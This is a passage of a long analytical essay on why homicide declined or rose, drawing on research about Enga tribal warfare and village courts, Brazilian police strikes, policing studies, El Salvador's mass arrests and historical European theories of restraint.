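The Enga live in clans of roughly 350 to 1,000 people, which fought their wars with bows and arrows until 1990. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who has worked there since 1985, used to watch the fighting from a hill while she ate lunch. Clans had kept guns out of warfare to avoid carnage. In 1990 some young men broke with that custom, and their rivals armed themselves in response.

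Businessmen and politicians supplied high-powered rifles, and more rifles came from the police and army. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles, and clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos". One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the old way, youths with rifles replied, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone."

The elders' authority had been weakening before the rifles came. Older men had once controlled younger ones through bachelors' cults, which taught discipline and delayed marriage until a man was 25 to 30. *When marital institutions break down* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2021) reports that these cults had already ended in Wiessner's study area by 1985. Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars* adds that the guns arrived when an unusually large number of young men had little education. The rise in deaths may therefore have had several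 causes, although the switch from arrows to semiautomatic rifles is the most obvious one.

In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu (2012) compared data on warfare before colonial rule with 501 recent wars, and studied 129 customary court sessions to see how people made peace. They defined a war as an organised armed conflict between political communities that ended in a peace agreement, so many of the wars they counted were small.

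Before colonial rule, the average war killed 3.7 people. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), a summary of the study, gives later averages of 19 for 1991–95, 17 for 1996–2000, 10 for 2001–05 and 5 for 2006–10. The share of wars that killed more than 50 people fell from 9 per cent in the first of these periods to 1 per cent in the last, while the share that killed five or fewer rose from 23 to 74 per cent. The wars killed 4,816 people over the twenty years, or about 50 to 60 per 100,000 people a year in a population of 400,000 to 500,000.

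These averages are deaths per war, and they exaggerate the improvement because the number of wars kept rising until about 2009. The average over all 501 wars was a little under 10 deaths, so well over half of them must have taken place in the second decade. But total deaths fell steadily from 2005, and by 2010 and 2011 there were few wars of any size.

### How village courts settled wars

Wiessner's *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* describes several kinds of court where Enga people can take a dispute. One or two local leaders may hold a "worry court" on the spot to stop a quarrel from growing. Village courts, which the state recognises, handle matters such as theft, assault and broken marriages. A higher branch called Operation Mekim Save deals with conflicts between clans. Its senior magistrates hear both sides in the open air, over several sessions if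 necessary, until they agree on compensation, usually in pigs and cash.

Relatives and neighbours help the offender to pay. Wiessner followed up 42 village court cases and found that the offender's side had paid more than the court ordered in 27. Distant relatives and people outside the family made up 39 per cent of the helpers. Repeat offenders got less help. These disputes were less serious than war, but payments between clans work in much the same way. The victims' clan receives wealth and a public admission of responsibility, which makes revenge less necessary. The killer's clan has to provide the pigs for the payment, so its members have a reason to restrain him next time.

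Only 10 per cent of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or jail. The others often failed because witnesses did not appear. In the intertribal courts, 98 per cent of cases produced a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate one. IIRP, an institute for restorative justice, summarises a case in which a man raped and killed a mother of five. Her husband chose the village court because compensation would help him to remarry and pay his children's school fees. But the killer may remain free to kill again.

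The courts alone cannot explain the peace. Operation Mekim Save began in 1982, before the guns arrived, and young men ignored it for years. Wiessner gives three reasons for the change: people were exhausted and ruined by war, the courts then offered them a familiar way to stop, and the churches lent support. This order of events is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of equally exhausted clans without such courts, so it cannot show how many lives the courts saved.

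Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that the peace might not last. They pointed to a growing number of discontented young men and to political conflict over natural resources. They also expected that as clans grew, people would be less willing to pay for the crimes of relatives they barely knew.

### The return of large killings

Ten years later, the warning looked justified. For *Putting Data Around Intergroup Violence and Sorcery Accusation–Related Violence* (2024), Forsyth, Kipongi and colleagues searched Papua New Guinea's two daily newspapers for 2018 to 2022 and found 281 incidents of group violence with 1,896 reported deaths. Enga had 79 of the incidents, the most of any province. The death toll is very rough because the researchers counted "several" deaths as three and "many" as ten. They regard their totals as minimums.

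The fighting later became much deadlier. In August 2023 a land dispute between two Enga tribes killed around 150 people, according to International IDEA's *Papua New Guinea* (2023). The whole province had averaged 20 deaths a month from 1991 to 2010. In February 2024 gunmen with military-style rifles fought a battle in the Wapenamanda district. Police counted 64 bodies afterwards, according to PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024). *The Worsening Trend of Violence in Papua New Guinea* (Alois, 2024), an interview published by the conflict monitor ACLED, gives a lower figure of at least 49.

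The government and tribal leaders negotiated a ceasefire that March and signed peace accords in July. In October, police reported a killing that breached an accord (NBC PNG, *Wapenamanda tribal peace accord broken*, 2024). Larger-scale fighting returned to the district in August 2025, after a man was shot dead at an event attended by the local member of parliament. The fighting killed 31 people.

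*Re Tribal Fighting in Wapenamanda* (Ellis, 2025), a ruling by the National Court judge in Enga, shows how little the state could do. Both tribes had defied police orders to stop fighting. When the court summoned two school principals to give evidence, the police had no fuel to deliver the summons, so the judge paid for the fuel himself. The tribes signed a peace agreement on 21 November, but fighting broke out again the next day, as Ellis recorded in a later ruling.

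UCDP's *Papua New Guinea* lists this as the country's only active tribal conflict of 2025, and total deaths were well below those of 2024. But UCDP includes only conflicts that kill at least 25 people in a year, and Enga also had smaller ones. The violence continued into 2026. In January, NBC PNG's *Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border* (2026) reported that a married couple had been killed in breach of another ceasefire. Dumavi's *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province* (2026) reports that in August Enga's governor backed a national gun amnesty, asked for more police and urged people to cooperate with village court magistrates.

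Several of the dangers that Wiessner and Pupu named seem to have contributed. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan 2026) finds that violence is concentrated near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long fought over land and royalties. *The state of contemporary intergroup conflict in the Papua New Guinea Highlands* (Forsyth 2024), a review of thirty years of research, concludes that national politics has become entangled in local feuds, and that this has weakened both state and customary ways of preventing them. For example, some politicians arm their supporters before elections.

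Neglect of peacemaking may also have contributed. Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen argue in *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (2025) that customary peacemaking went on long after the fighting stopped, whereas local mediators today lack money even for transport. They also note that only a handful of people in each community use the guns, and that earlier attempts to buy the weapons back in Enga failed.

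### How long adaptation took

In both societies people adapted while keeping their guns. Ngāpuhi's musket raids began in 1818, and the wars wound down about fifteen years later. In Enga, wars were still almost as deadly in the late 1990s as at the start of the decade, and the average toll did not come close to its level before colonial rule, 3.7 deaths per war, until 2006–10. At that earlier rate, the 501 wars would have killed about 1,850 people instead of 4,816. By this rough measure, the delay in adapting led to some 3,000 additional deaths, assuming that guns did not affect the number of wars.

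Equal armament may have reduced fighting in New Zealand, but it did not quickly do so in Enga, where rivals had been in an arms race from the beginning. One possible reason is that a trench protects people against an assault on their fort but does little against an ambush on a road. Hired gunmen also have less to fear from retaliation than men who live next to their enemies.

The difference in defences may also explain why Enga's recovery was easier to reverse. A tribe that had learned to build musket-proof forts could keep building them, whereas the Enga courts worked only while young men with rifles accepted the settlements and their relatives kept paying.

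Two cases cannot establish how long adaptation usually takes. These two are well known because the killing was so severe, and places where guns arrived quickly and little happened would have attracted less attention. Both societies already fought frequent wars and were going through other upheavals at the time, and neither had police able to stop a war early. Even in 2024, Papua New Guinea had only about one police officer for every 1,845 people, according to ACLED. It is therefore hard to say how much of the damage came from the sudden arrival of guns and how much from the weakness or absence of a state.

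## How much of the decline came from states and police?

The countries of Western Europe eventually acquired effective police forces, unlike Enga, or New Zealand before British rule. Modern studies leave little doubt that police prevent killings. But they are much harder to credit with the long European decline, since nearly all of England's decline came before London had a professional police force.

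### How a state can reduce killing

The most familiar route is the threat of punishment. The economist Gary Becker put it into a formula in 1968:

expected utility of a crime = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is what the offender gains, f is the amount he would give to avoid the punishment, p is the chance that he is punished, and U is the value he puts on each outcome. If he values every dollar equally, he gains on average whenever p is less than Y divided by f. For example, if a robbery brings in $1,000 and the robber would give $10,000 to avoid the sentence, he gains on average as long as the chance of punishment is below 10 per cent. A state can deter him by catching more robbers or by punishing them more harshly.

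Prison also stops people who never weigh the risk of punishment, because it confines them for a time. Of the four factors, confinement reduces the number of people able to attack, while the threat of punishment reduces the attempt rate.

Courts also lower the attempt rate, because a family that can get compensation or a conviction has less reason to take revenge. The Enga village courts settled wars this way. A state that protects people also removes a reason to strike first. Two armed men who have quarrelled may each prefer to leave the other alone but fear being attacked in the night. If both expect the authorities to step in, neither needs to strike first.

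### Courts and homicide in early modern Europe

In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher called Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled this an "honourable manslaughter". Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and went on to live a respectable life. Eisner gives many signs that this attitude was common. Medieval courts treated killings in anger or in defence of honour leniently, and most people thought it legitimate for a family to avenge its dead.

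Over the sixteenth century, judges took over homicide cases from families. In Zurich, the peace of the city came to matter more than the defence of honour between 1480 and 1530. In Germany, private settlements for killings had become unusual by 1600. The historian Xavier Rousseaux thinks this harsher treatment helped bring homicide down, and the dates fit reasonably well. England fits too, because its kings had claimed jurisdiction over all homicides since Norman times and its medieval homicide rate, though very uncertain, was the lowest of the regions in Eisner's data.

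Elsewhere, the decline in homicide matches the growth of state power less closely. The French historian Robert Muchembled objects that homicide fell steeply in the Low Countries, which never developed a strong central government. Italy's medieval and early modern cities employed one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, compared with about one for every 400 in the United States today, yet homicide stayed high in Italy long after it had fallen in northern Europe. Historians also do not believe that the public executions of the period did much to reduce crime.

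Muchembled's objection counts heavily against the idea that absolute monarchs pacified Europe, but less against the role of state capacity, a government's ability to tax, enforce law and settle disputes. A Dutch city could do all of these without a powerful king. Italian cities seem to have lacked a public that accepted their authority. Peter Blastenbrei, who studied Rome, describes a deep rift between southern Europeans and their governments at a time when northerners were coming to see the state as legitimate.

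Randolph Roth makes a stronger claim about New England, where homicide dropped suddenly at one point between 1630 and 1800. He found that the drop coincided with a surge of Protestant and racial solidarity, as the colonists fought Native Americans and the French and rebelled against their own Catholic king. It did not coincide with stronger courts, better policing or greater prosperity. On this account, people killed one another less because they trusted their neighbours and their government more. Eisner, too, thinks the European decline matches trust better than coercion.

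This explanation is plausible but very hard to test. Nobody surveyed colonists about trust, and people may come to trust a government because killings have already become rare. Trust and force may also work together, since a court can punish few killers if nobody will testify. Solidarity among colonists also contributed to killings in war, which their homicide rate leaves out.

Two later facts limit how much the growth of the state can explain. England's long fall in homicide was almost over decades before the Metropolitan Police began patrolling London in 1829. Violence then rose after about 1960 while Western European governments were expanding, as Eisner points out in *Modernity Strikes Back?* (2008). The increase came mainly from men fighting other men in public places, the kind of violence that had fallen most in the previous century.

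### When police stop work

Police strikes come close to showing what would have happened without police, which the historical record cannot show. Brazil's military police, the uniformed officers who patrol the streets, went on strike 52 times between 1997 and 2017, although the constitution forbids them to.

The most notorious strike began in Espírito Santo in early February 2017. Officers' wives and other relatives blocked the barracks gates so that the officers inside could say they were unable to leave. The police union counted 8 homicides on the Saturday, 17 on the Sunday and 43 on the Monday (Bachett and Caruso, 2025, *Greves policiais*). Shops, schools and health centres closed, looters emptied stores in several towns, and the federal government sent in soldiers. Bachett and Caruso think the violence took a few days to peak because people needed time to realise that nobody would answer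 an emergency call. People learned this from news reports and videos of looting.

The strike lasted 22 days, and different bodies put the number of homicides at 210, 215 or 224. The size of the increase depends on the normal rate, which is uncertain. Bachett and Caruso give a normal rate of six killings a day, which would mean an increase of 60 to 70 per cent. But they also say that the 43 killings on the Monday were half of a normal month's total, which implies a normal rate of about three a day and that killings tripled during the strike. Some of the killers may have been policemen. Residents of poor districts reported that a death squad was carrying out executions, and suspicion fell on officers linked to the strike.

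Two earlier strikes allow a better comparison. Police in the north-eastern state of Ceará struck for six days around New Year 2012, and police in Bahia, also in the north-east, struck for twelve days soon afterwards. *Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022) uses daily crime records to compare each state with neighbouring areas whose police kept working, so that anything affecting the whole region would cancel out. Murders rose by 147 per cent in Ceará, where at least 70 per cent of officers left the streets, and by 77 per cent in Bahia, where at least 30 per cent did.

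Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, applied a similar method to 29 military police strikes since 2000 and found that homicides were 45 per cent above average during the strikes. Shootings in public places drove the increase. Deaths in car accidents did not rise, and there was no effect when the analysis was repeated with each strike's start date moved a month earlier. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, found an increase of only 16 per cent for strikes between 2010 and 2014, but they used monthly totals. If killings rose by 80 per cent during a six-day strike, the total for a 30-day month would rise by 16 per cent, so the two results are closer than they look.

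Mancha also found that during a police strike in 2020, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 per cent of the additional deaths in disputed districts of Fortaleza, where two gangs were fighting over the drug trade. Mancha's explanation resembles the old argument that people attack first for fear of being attacked. When police are on patrol, a war would harm both gangs, so they tolerate each other. Once the patrols stop, a gang risks less by attacking, and neither can trust the other to hold back.

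These strikes show what happens when a violent place suddenly loses most of its patrols and everyone knows it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in an orderly town, or of the effect of hiring a few more officers.

### What an extra officer does

The effect of a few more officers is hard to estimate because cities tend to hire police when crime is rising, which can make police look useless or even harmful. The records are also unreliable. The FBI recorded 28,614 officers in New York in 2003, a quarter fewer than the year before, but the department's own files list 36,700. Errors like this make the measured effect of police too small, because they add changes in police numbers that never happened and so could not have affected crime.

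Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, dealt with errors in police counts by using a second, independent count from the Census Bureau and relying on changes that appeared in both. With data on American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that a 10 per cent larger force reduces murders by about 7 per cent, with a margin of error from 2 to 12 per cent. Earlier studies that ignored the errors had estimated an effect four or five times too small.

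*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) followed 242 cities from 1981 to 2018. It used the same correction and a second method based on federal grants for hiring police, whose timing had little to do with local crime. The first method gave an estimate of one homicide prevented per year for every 17 extra officers, and the second gave one for every 10, at a cost of $1.6 million to $2.7 million per life saved. Relative to population, the benefit was twice as large for Black residents as for white residents.

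The officers seem to have prevented killings mostly by being present. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes because fewer of those crimes took place, and they did not solve a noticeably larger share of homicides. But each additional officer made between 7 and 22 more arrests a year for minor offences such as drinking in public or possessing drugs, and these arrests fell disproportionately on Black residents. By either method, a city makes well over a hundred minor arrests for each life it saves.

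An effect of this size is valuable but cannot explain large swings in homicide. By Chalfin and McCrary's central estimate, police forces would have had to double to produce the 38 per cent fall in the American murder rate after 2022. Even by their highest estimate, forces would have had to grow by half, and they did not grow by anything like that much. Better use of the same officers could have contributed, since these estimates cover only the effect of changing the number of officers.

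### El Salvador's mass arrests

El Salvador had about 103 homicides per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest rates of any country not at war. The official rate for 2024 was 1.9, lower than the United States' rate. No country's rate fell nearly as fast in the European record.

Most of the arrests came late in this period. In March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days, and President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of exception that suspended the right to a lawyer and allowed police to hold people for fifteen days without charge. Police and soldiers had arrested more than 80,000 people by the end of 2024, and about 1.7 per cent of the population was in prison, the highest share in the world. Bukele acknowledged that about 8,000 of those arrested were innocent and said they had been released. Local human rights groups had counted about 350 deaths in custody.

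The share of the fall attributable to the arrests depends partly on how the fall is measured. The homicide rate had already fallen to about 18 per 100,000 by 2021, so more than four-fifths of the absolute fall came before the state of exception. The proportional fall was larger afterwards, when the rate dropped by a factor of more than nine, compared with nearly six before.

The earlier part of the decline has several rival explanations. Killings were at a peak in 2015, after a truce between the gangs collapsed. Governments had already tightened control of the prisons and sent more police and soldiers onto the streets, and they had also bargained with the gangs. In December 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned two Salvadoran officials for secretly negotiating with gang leaders, who had agreed to keep killings down in return for money and better treatment in prison. Bukele denied this, but the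 sudden burst of killing three months later suggests that the leaders could raise and lower the level of violence.

The evidence that coercion reduced killings is much stronger after March 2022. The gangs lost control of neighbourhoods they had ruled for decades, which a bargain could not easily explain. The official homicide count now omits people killed by the police and some bodies found in hidden graves, but even if the true rate for 2024 was three times the official one, it was still below 6 per 100,000 people.

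If the arrests caused the whole drop from 18 to 1.9, they prevented about 1,000 killings a year in a country of just over six million people. That would be one killing prevented a year for roughly every 80 people detained. Many Salvadorans think the arrests were worth it. The government has not shown that it could have kept the gains while giving those people trials, or that it needed to arrest so many.

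### Killing by governments

A government strong enough to imprison one person in sixty can also kill many people. Homicide statistics don't capture this, because they omit executions, killings by police on duty and deaths in war. Brazilian police killed 3,320 people in 2015, or 1.6 per 100,000 residents, which is higher than England's rate for all homicides in the late twentieth century.

The worst governments did far more harm. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, in massacres, camps and deliberate famines. Many historians think the number is far too high. Even half that number would average roughly 35 deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide, not much below the average homicide rate Eisner found for fifteenth-century Europe.

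The deaths Rummel counted were concentrated in a few countries and a few decades, and most citizens of strong states were never in such danger. Whether state power helps defences keep pace therefore depends on whether the test is the average year or the worst case. A capable state tends to lower the average number of killings in ordinary years, but it also raises the worst case, because a government that turns on its own people can use the same registers, railways and police that make the state effective against criminals. Elections, courts and a free press are defences against such a government, and El Salvador has been weakening its own.

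### Police solved fewer murders

If fear of punishment deters killing, killings should rise when police catch a smaller share of killers. The United States seems to offer a test. Police "clear" a homicide when they arrest and charge someone, or when they identify the killer but cannot make an arrest, for instance because he is dead. The national clearance rate fell from 93 per cent in 1962 to 64 per cent in 1994, according to *The Sixty-Year Trajectory of Homicide Clearance Rates* (Cook and Mancik, 2024). The later figures below come from *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (Asher, 2026), and the murder rates come from the FBI.

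| Years | Share of murders cleared | Murders per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 93% | 4.6 |
| 1994 | 64% | 9.0 |
| 2000–2009 | about 63% | about 5.5 |
| 2021–2022 | about 50% | about 6.7 |
| 2025 | 66.5% | 4.1 |

The first two rows fit the idea that solving murders deters them. Clearance fell by almost a third and the murder rate nearly doubled, so uncleared murders rose about tenfold, from 0.3 to 3.2 per 100,000 people. The next row does not fit, because murder fell by about 40 per cent after 1994 although clearance did not improve. The two moved in opposite directions again after 2020, but the fall in murder could easily have raised clearance, because detectives with fewer new murders have more time for each one.

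The old clearance rates may also overstate how many murders police solved. ASIS International's *Nearly Half of All U.S. Murders Went Unsolved in 2020* cites Jeff Asher's point that many departments in the 1960s and 1970s reported solving 90 to 100 per cent of their murders. Philip Cook suggested in The Marshall Project's *As Murders Spiked, Police Solved About Half in 2020* (2022) that the standards for making an arrest may have risen since then. A murder counted as solved if police made an arrest on weak evidence, even if the suspect was innocent. In Chicago the share of homicides leading to an arrest fell from 91 per cent in 1965 to 57 per cent in 1994. Cook and Lopez (2024), in *Explaining the Extraordinary Decline in Chicago’s Homicide Arrest Rates*, weigh higher standards against the possibility that cases became harder to solve. To the extent that Cook is right about standards, killers'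 risk of arrest fell by less than the table suggests.

Punishment also became much harsher. The American imprisonment rate rose roughly fivefold between the early 1970s and 2000, so the average killer may have faced a longer expected sentence in 1994 than in 1962 despite the lower chance of arrest. In Becker's formula, a harsher punishment (f) can make up for a lower chance of being caught (p). But murder rose for much of that time, which suggests that long sentences are a poor substitute for catching people, or that other causes of violence were stronger.

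This is consistent with the evidence that police prevent killings, because patrols can prevent them without solving more cases. Mancha's data offer weak support for this. Brazil's civil police, who investigate crimes, went on strike 194 times, and homicides during those strikes averaged about the same as at other times. That is only a raw average, and would-be killers might well be less deterred if detectives stayed away for years. But the clearance record is evidence against a simple version of the deterrence account, in which the murder rate falls as the chance of being caught rises.

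### What policing depends on

Police need to be able to identify the attacker. Most of the killings in medieval court rolls grew out of quarrels between people who knew each other, often with witnesses present. A gun lets someone kill from a distance and leave quickly, and gun homicides with Black victims account for most of the fall in clearance rates that Cook and Mancik describe. Cook (2026), in *Unsolved Shootings*, estimates that criminal assailants shot about 75,000 Americans in 2024, 15,000 of them fatally, and that police failed to arrest the shooter in almost two-thirds of cases. Police are more likely to catch someone who attacks repeatedly. If the chance of arrest is one in three each time, someone who shoots three people on separate occasions has a 70 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Someone who needs to attack only once does not face that added risk.

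Police also have to be able to notice or trace the act. During the police strike in Ceará, carjackings rose more than sixfold, while thefts of parked cars barely changed. This is probably because patrols pose little risk to someone stealing an empty car at night even in normal times, so thieves gain little when patrols stop.

Witnesses matter as much as patrols. State courts in Enga often failed to convict because nobody came to testify, and Blastenbrei's Romans had police all around them but distrusted their rulers. Roth's emphasis on trust is probably most useful here, since people who see the police as an enemy are unlikely to help them find a killer.

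Finally, the offender has to fear punishment. A man who expects to die in his attack loses nothing by a prison sentence, so f in Becker's formula is close to zero and the risk of arrest will not deter him, however high it is. Someone who attacks from a country that will not extradite him is also undeterred, because p is close to zero. Police can still stop a suicidal attacker beforehand, but only if his preparations leave traces or someone who knows about them reports them.

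## How much of the decline came from changed norms?

England's homicide rate had fallen most of the way to its modern level before London had professional police, so many historians look for the cause in people's habits and values. A norm that makes men ashamed to draw a knife over a tavern insult lowers the rate of attempted violence even when no police officer is nearby.

### Elias's civilising process

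The German sociologist Norbert Elias gave the most influential account of such a change in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). He argued that Europeans had slowly become better at controlling their impulses because of changes in who held power and how people made a living.

In the Middle Ages a lord kept his land by fighting for it, so a taste for battle could serve him well. Kings then built armies and tax systems, and by the seventeenth century they had taken over much of the use of force inside their territories. A nobleman now had to compete for favour at court, where tact and foresight were more useful than skill at fighting. Growing trade also made people depend on long chains of customers, suppliers and officials whom they had to avoid offending. Those who could hold their tempers and plan ahead did better. Over generations, restraint that had begun as fear of the consequences became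 a habit. *Violence and the civilizing process* (Spierenburg, 2001) describes how lower ranks copied the manners of the court, and how courtiers refined theirs further to stay distinct.

This theory differs from deterrence in holding that restraint begins as calculation and becomes habit. If only fear of the police held people back, a police strike should turn large numbers of them into killers. Murders rose steeply during the Brazilian police strikes, but almost all people still did not kill anyone.

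Eisner discusses other possible sources of restraint. Max Weber saw early Protestantism as a vast effort to discipline people, demanding sobriety, duty and constant examination of one's conscience. From the mid-sixteenth century, authorities across Europe issued many rules about drinking, feasts, clothing and church attendance, while schools and early capitalist workshops trained people to follow a routine. In Swedish towns, the historians Arne Jarrick and Johan Söderberg found no growth in state intervention that could explain the drop in violence after about 1630. The drop coincided instead with Lutheran teaching on sin, human dignity and sympathy for the weak. Religious discipline explains the differences between parts of Europe less well, because the Catholic Church ran a similar campaign and Italian homicide rates stayed high.

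Émile Durkheim, writing forty years before Elias, argued that killing declined as people came to see themselves as individuals and stopped feeling a sacred duty to their group. A man who waits months to ambush his brother's killer has plenty of self-control, but he believes his family's honour requires a death. But group ties can also prevent killing, as they did when Enga clans shared the cost of compensation.

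### The decline of fights between men

Some kinds of killing declined far more than others. Eisner collected about thirty estimates from England, the Netherlands, Germany and France of the share of homicide victims who were women. Multiplying these shares by his approximate homicide rates gives separate rates for male and female victims, per 100,000 residents a year.

| Period | Women among victims | Homicide rate | Killings of men | Killings of women |
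|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–16th centuries | 7% | 30 | 28 | 2.1 |
| 17th century | 13% | 8 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 18th century | 27% | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Killings of men fell about thirteenfold, while killings of women fell by roughly 60 per cent. The difference between family killings and all other killings was even larger. About 5 per cent of homicides in thirteenth-century England were within the family, compared with 55 per cent in the 1850s and 1860s. Given the overall homicide rate in each period, family killings roughly halved, from 1.1 to 0.55 per 100,000 residents, while other killings fell more than fortyfold.

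Most of the killings that disappeared had resulted from public fights between men who knew each other. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 per cent of ninety recorded homicides took place in or just outside taverns. Knife fighting in Amsterdam had become a lower-class habit by the late seventeenth century and had almost died out a century later. Insults also came to matter much less, and from about 1650 northern Europeans became less alarmed by slander.

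This pattern counts against any explanation that should apply equally in every setting, such as a general gain in self-control. People also lose their tempers at home, so greater self-control should have protected wives and children too. A change in the code of honour fits the figures better, because that code governed how a man responded to another man in front of witnesses. But medieval records may have missed many killings inside the home, which would exaggerate the contrast.

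### Eisner's four hypotheses

In *From swords to words* (2015), Eisner tried to turn Elias's broad theory into claims that data could contradict. His lecture based on that work, *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, sets out four hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that political elites became peaceful before everyone else. To test it, Eisner recorded how 1,513 European monarchs died between 600 and 1800. Murder caused 15 per cent of the deaths, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of the study. This is about one murder for every hundred years of rule, or some 25 times the average homicide rate in fifteenth-century Europe. The risk fell greatly over the period. Eisner also searched the entries for 25,621 men in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* for violent deaths. In *From the Past to the Future of Violence*, Eisner (2017) concludes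 that private killing among elites declined before fights between ordinary men did.

Local studies also suggest that elites gave up violence first. Nobles made up 4 per cent of the population of fourteenth-century Venice but 22 per cent of those recorded for assault. In Amsterdam, Spierenburg found that wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after 1620 while poorer men went on fighting with knives. In Sardinia, where homicide was still very common in the late eighteenth century, nobles killed at about the same rate as everyone else.

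Elite pacification is the best-supported of the four hypotheses, but that support does not show that ordinary people learned restraint from their superiors. Kings may have become safer because clear rules of succession removed the incentive to murder them, rather than because people's character changed.

Eisner's second hypothesis links the decline to a change in punishment, from public displays of suffering to regulation, discipline and prison. He compared seventeen series of execution rates, mostly from European cities, with homicide rates, and both declined. The direction of cause is unclear, because fewer murders would also lead to fewer executions. The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. Spierenburg connects the death sentences of the sixteenth century with the growth of state power, and the average homicide rate in Eisner's data had already halved in that century, long before prisons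 replaced public punishment.

According to the literacy hypothesis, reading trained people in self-control. Eisner compared books printed per 1,000 inhabitants with homicide rates in thirteen regions, for each half-century from 1450 to 1800. With both on logarithmic scales, book production accounts statistically for 54 per cent of the variation in homicide, but almost anything that grew steadily over those 350 years would correlate strongly with falling homicide.

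Medieval Oxford is a good counterexample. *Broken Skulls and the State!* describes a study by Eisner and colleagues that estimates Oxford's homicide rate at 90 to 100 per 100,000 residents, against 20 to 30 in London and York. Any rate for such a small town is uncertain, but coroners' records describe three-quarters of the killers and victims as clerics, mostly students. These were some of the most educated young men in England. They lived in rival groups of "Northerners" and "Southerners". Their clerical status protected them from the ordinary courts, and church courts usually gave them penances or fines.

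The last hypothesis is that homicide rose after the 1950s as Western culture valued self-control less, and fell from the 1990s as discipline returned to favour. Eisner tracked how often English-language books mentioned nine themes, including narcissism, shame, politeness and zero tolerance. Of the four hypotheses, this one has the weakest evidence. Books in English are poor evidence about young men in Italy, and authors may write about zero tolerance because crime has risen. A related comparison uses alcohol consumption in England and Scandinavia since the nineteenth century as a sign of Victorian restraint, but drinking can also cause fights directly.

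### Is self-control the cause?

We can't test medieval people's self-control directly. Historians have often inferred it from the homicide rate, which makes it circular to then explain the homicide rate by a lack of self-control. Eisner tried to avoid this problem by using books and executions as evidence, but they measure self-control only indirectly. States, schools, churches and markets also grew together, so a correlation between the decline in homicide and any one of them may reflect the others.

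The homicide rates are also uncertain, because they depend on population estimates. *Hard numbers?* (Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, 2021) shows that better population estimates for Hertfordshire cut its homicide rate in the early seventeenth century from 17.4 per 100,000 residents to 3.6. Errors that large make fine comparisons between regions unreliable.

Several historians doubt that early violence was impulsive. Martin Dinges found that quarrels in eighteenth-century Paris followed a script of insults, threats and gestures, which gave both men chances to back down. Spierenburg replies that people who know a script by heart don't need to calculate, so a man can follow it in a rage. He admits that planned ambushes in feuds are harder to explain this way. Another objection is that homicide fell in the Low Countries without an absolute monarch. Spierenburg answers that a royal court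 was only one route to restraint. Louis XIV's nobles still carried swords, and they renounced violence more because of outside pressure than from habit.

Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make Elias's theory much harder to refute. If restraint can spread with or without a royal court, and if both scripted fights and sudden stabbings show weak self-control, little evidence could count against the theory.

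Spierenburg also suggests that if men's aggressive impulses double, killings quadruple, because men start more fights and a larger share of those fights end in death. By that reasoning, impulses had to weaken only about fivefold to produce the 29-fold fall in Eisner's average homicide rate between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. The exact relationship is a guess, but a modest change in behaviour could plausibly have had a large effect on deaths.

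Habits learned in childhood should shift over generations, so they don't easily explain why the American murder rate has risen and fallen sharply since 2020. In the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024), Roth argues that low homicide rates depend above all on successful nation building. Faith in a government can collapse within a few years, so his theory better explains sudden rises. Self-control may still help to explain why even a bad year in modern Europe is far less deadly than an ordinary one in the fifteenth century.

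### Mass killing by disciplined people

Germany, one of the most literate and orderly societies in Europe, organised the murder of about six million Jews in the six years after Elias's book appeared. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied some of the killers, the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, but offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen men accepted at first, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day. Browning attributes much of the men's participation to conformity and deference to authority.

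Spierenburg says that critics misread Elias if they think he predicted a decline in every kind of violence. A state that controls armed force can keep the peace among its inhabitants while directing collective violence at outsiders. In his later work on Germany, Elias treated Nazism as a breakdown of civilised restraint. Battalion 101 fits Spierenburg's account better, because its men kept control of themselves and followed orders that many found distressing. The self-control that stops a man from stabbing his neighbour in a quarrel may also help him carry out a massacre, so a low homicide rate gives little assurance that massacres won't happen.

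### Why so few people attempt mass killing

Almost any adult in a rich country could kill several strangers with a car. In 2006 Mohammed Taheri-Azar, a graduate of the University of North Carolina, drove a rented SUV into a crowd on its campus to avenge the deaths of Muslims abroad, injuring nine people but killing nobody. Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at the university, wondered why such attacks were so rare. In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), he estimated that global Islamist terrorist groups had recruited fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's Muslims since the attacks of September 2001. Spread over a decade, that is about one in a million a year.

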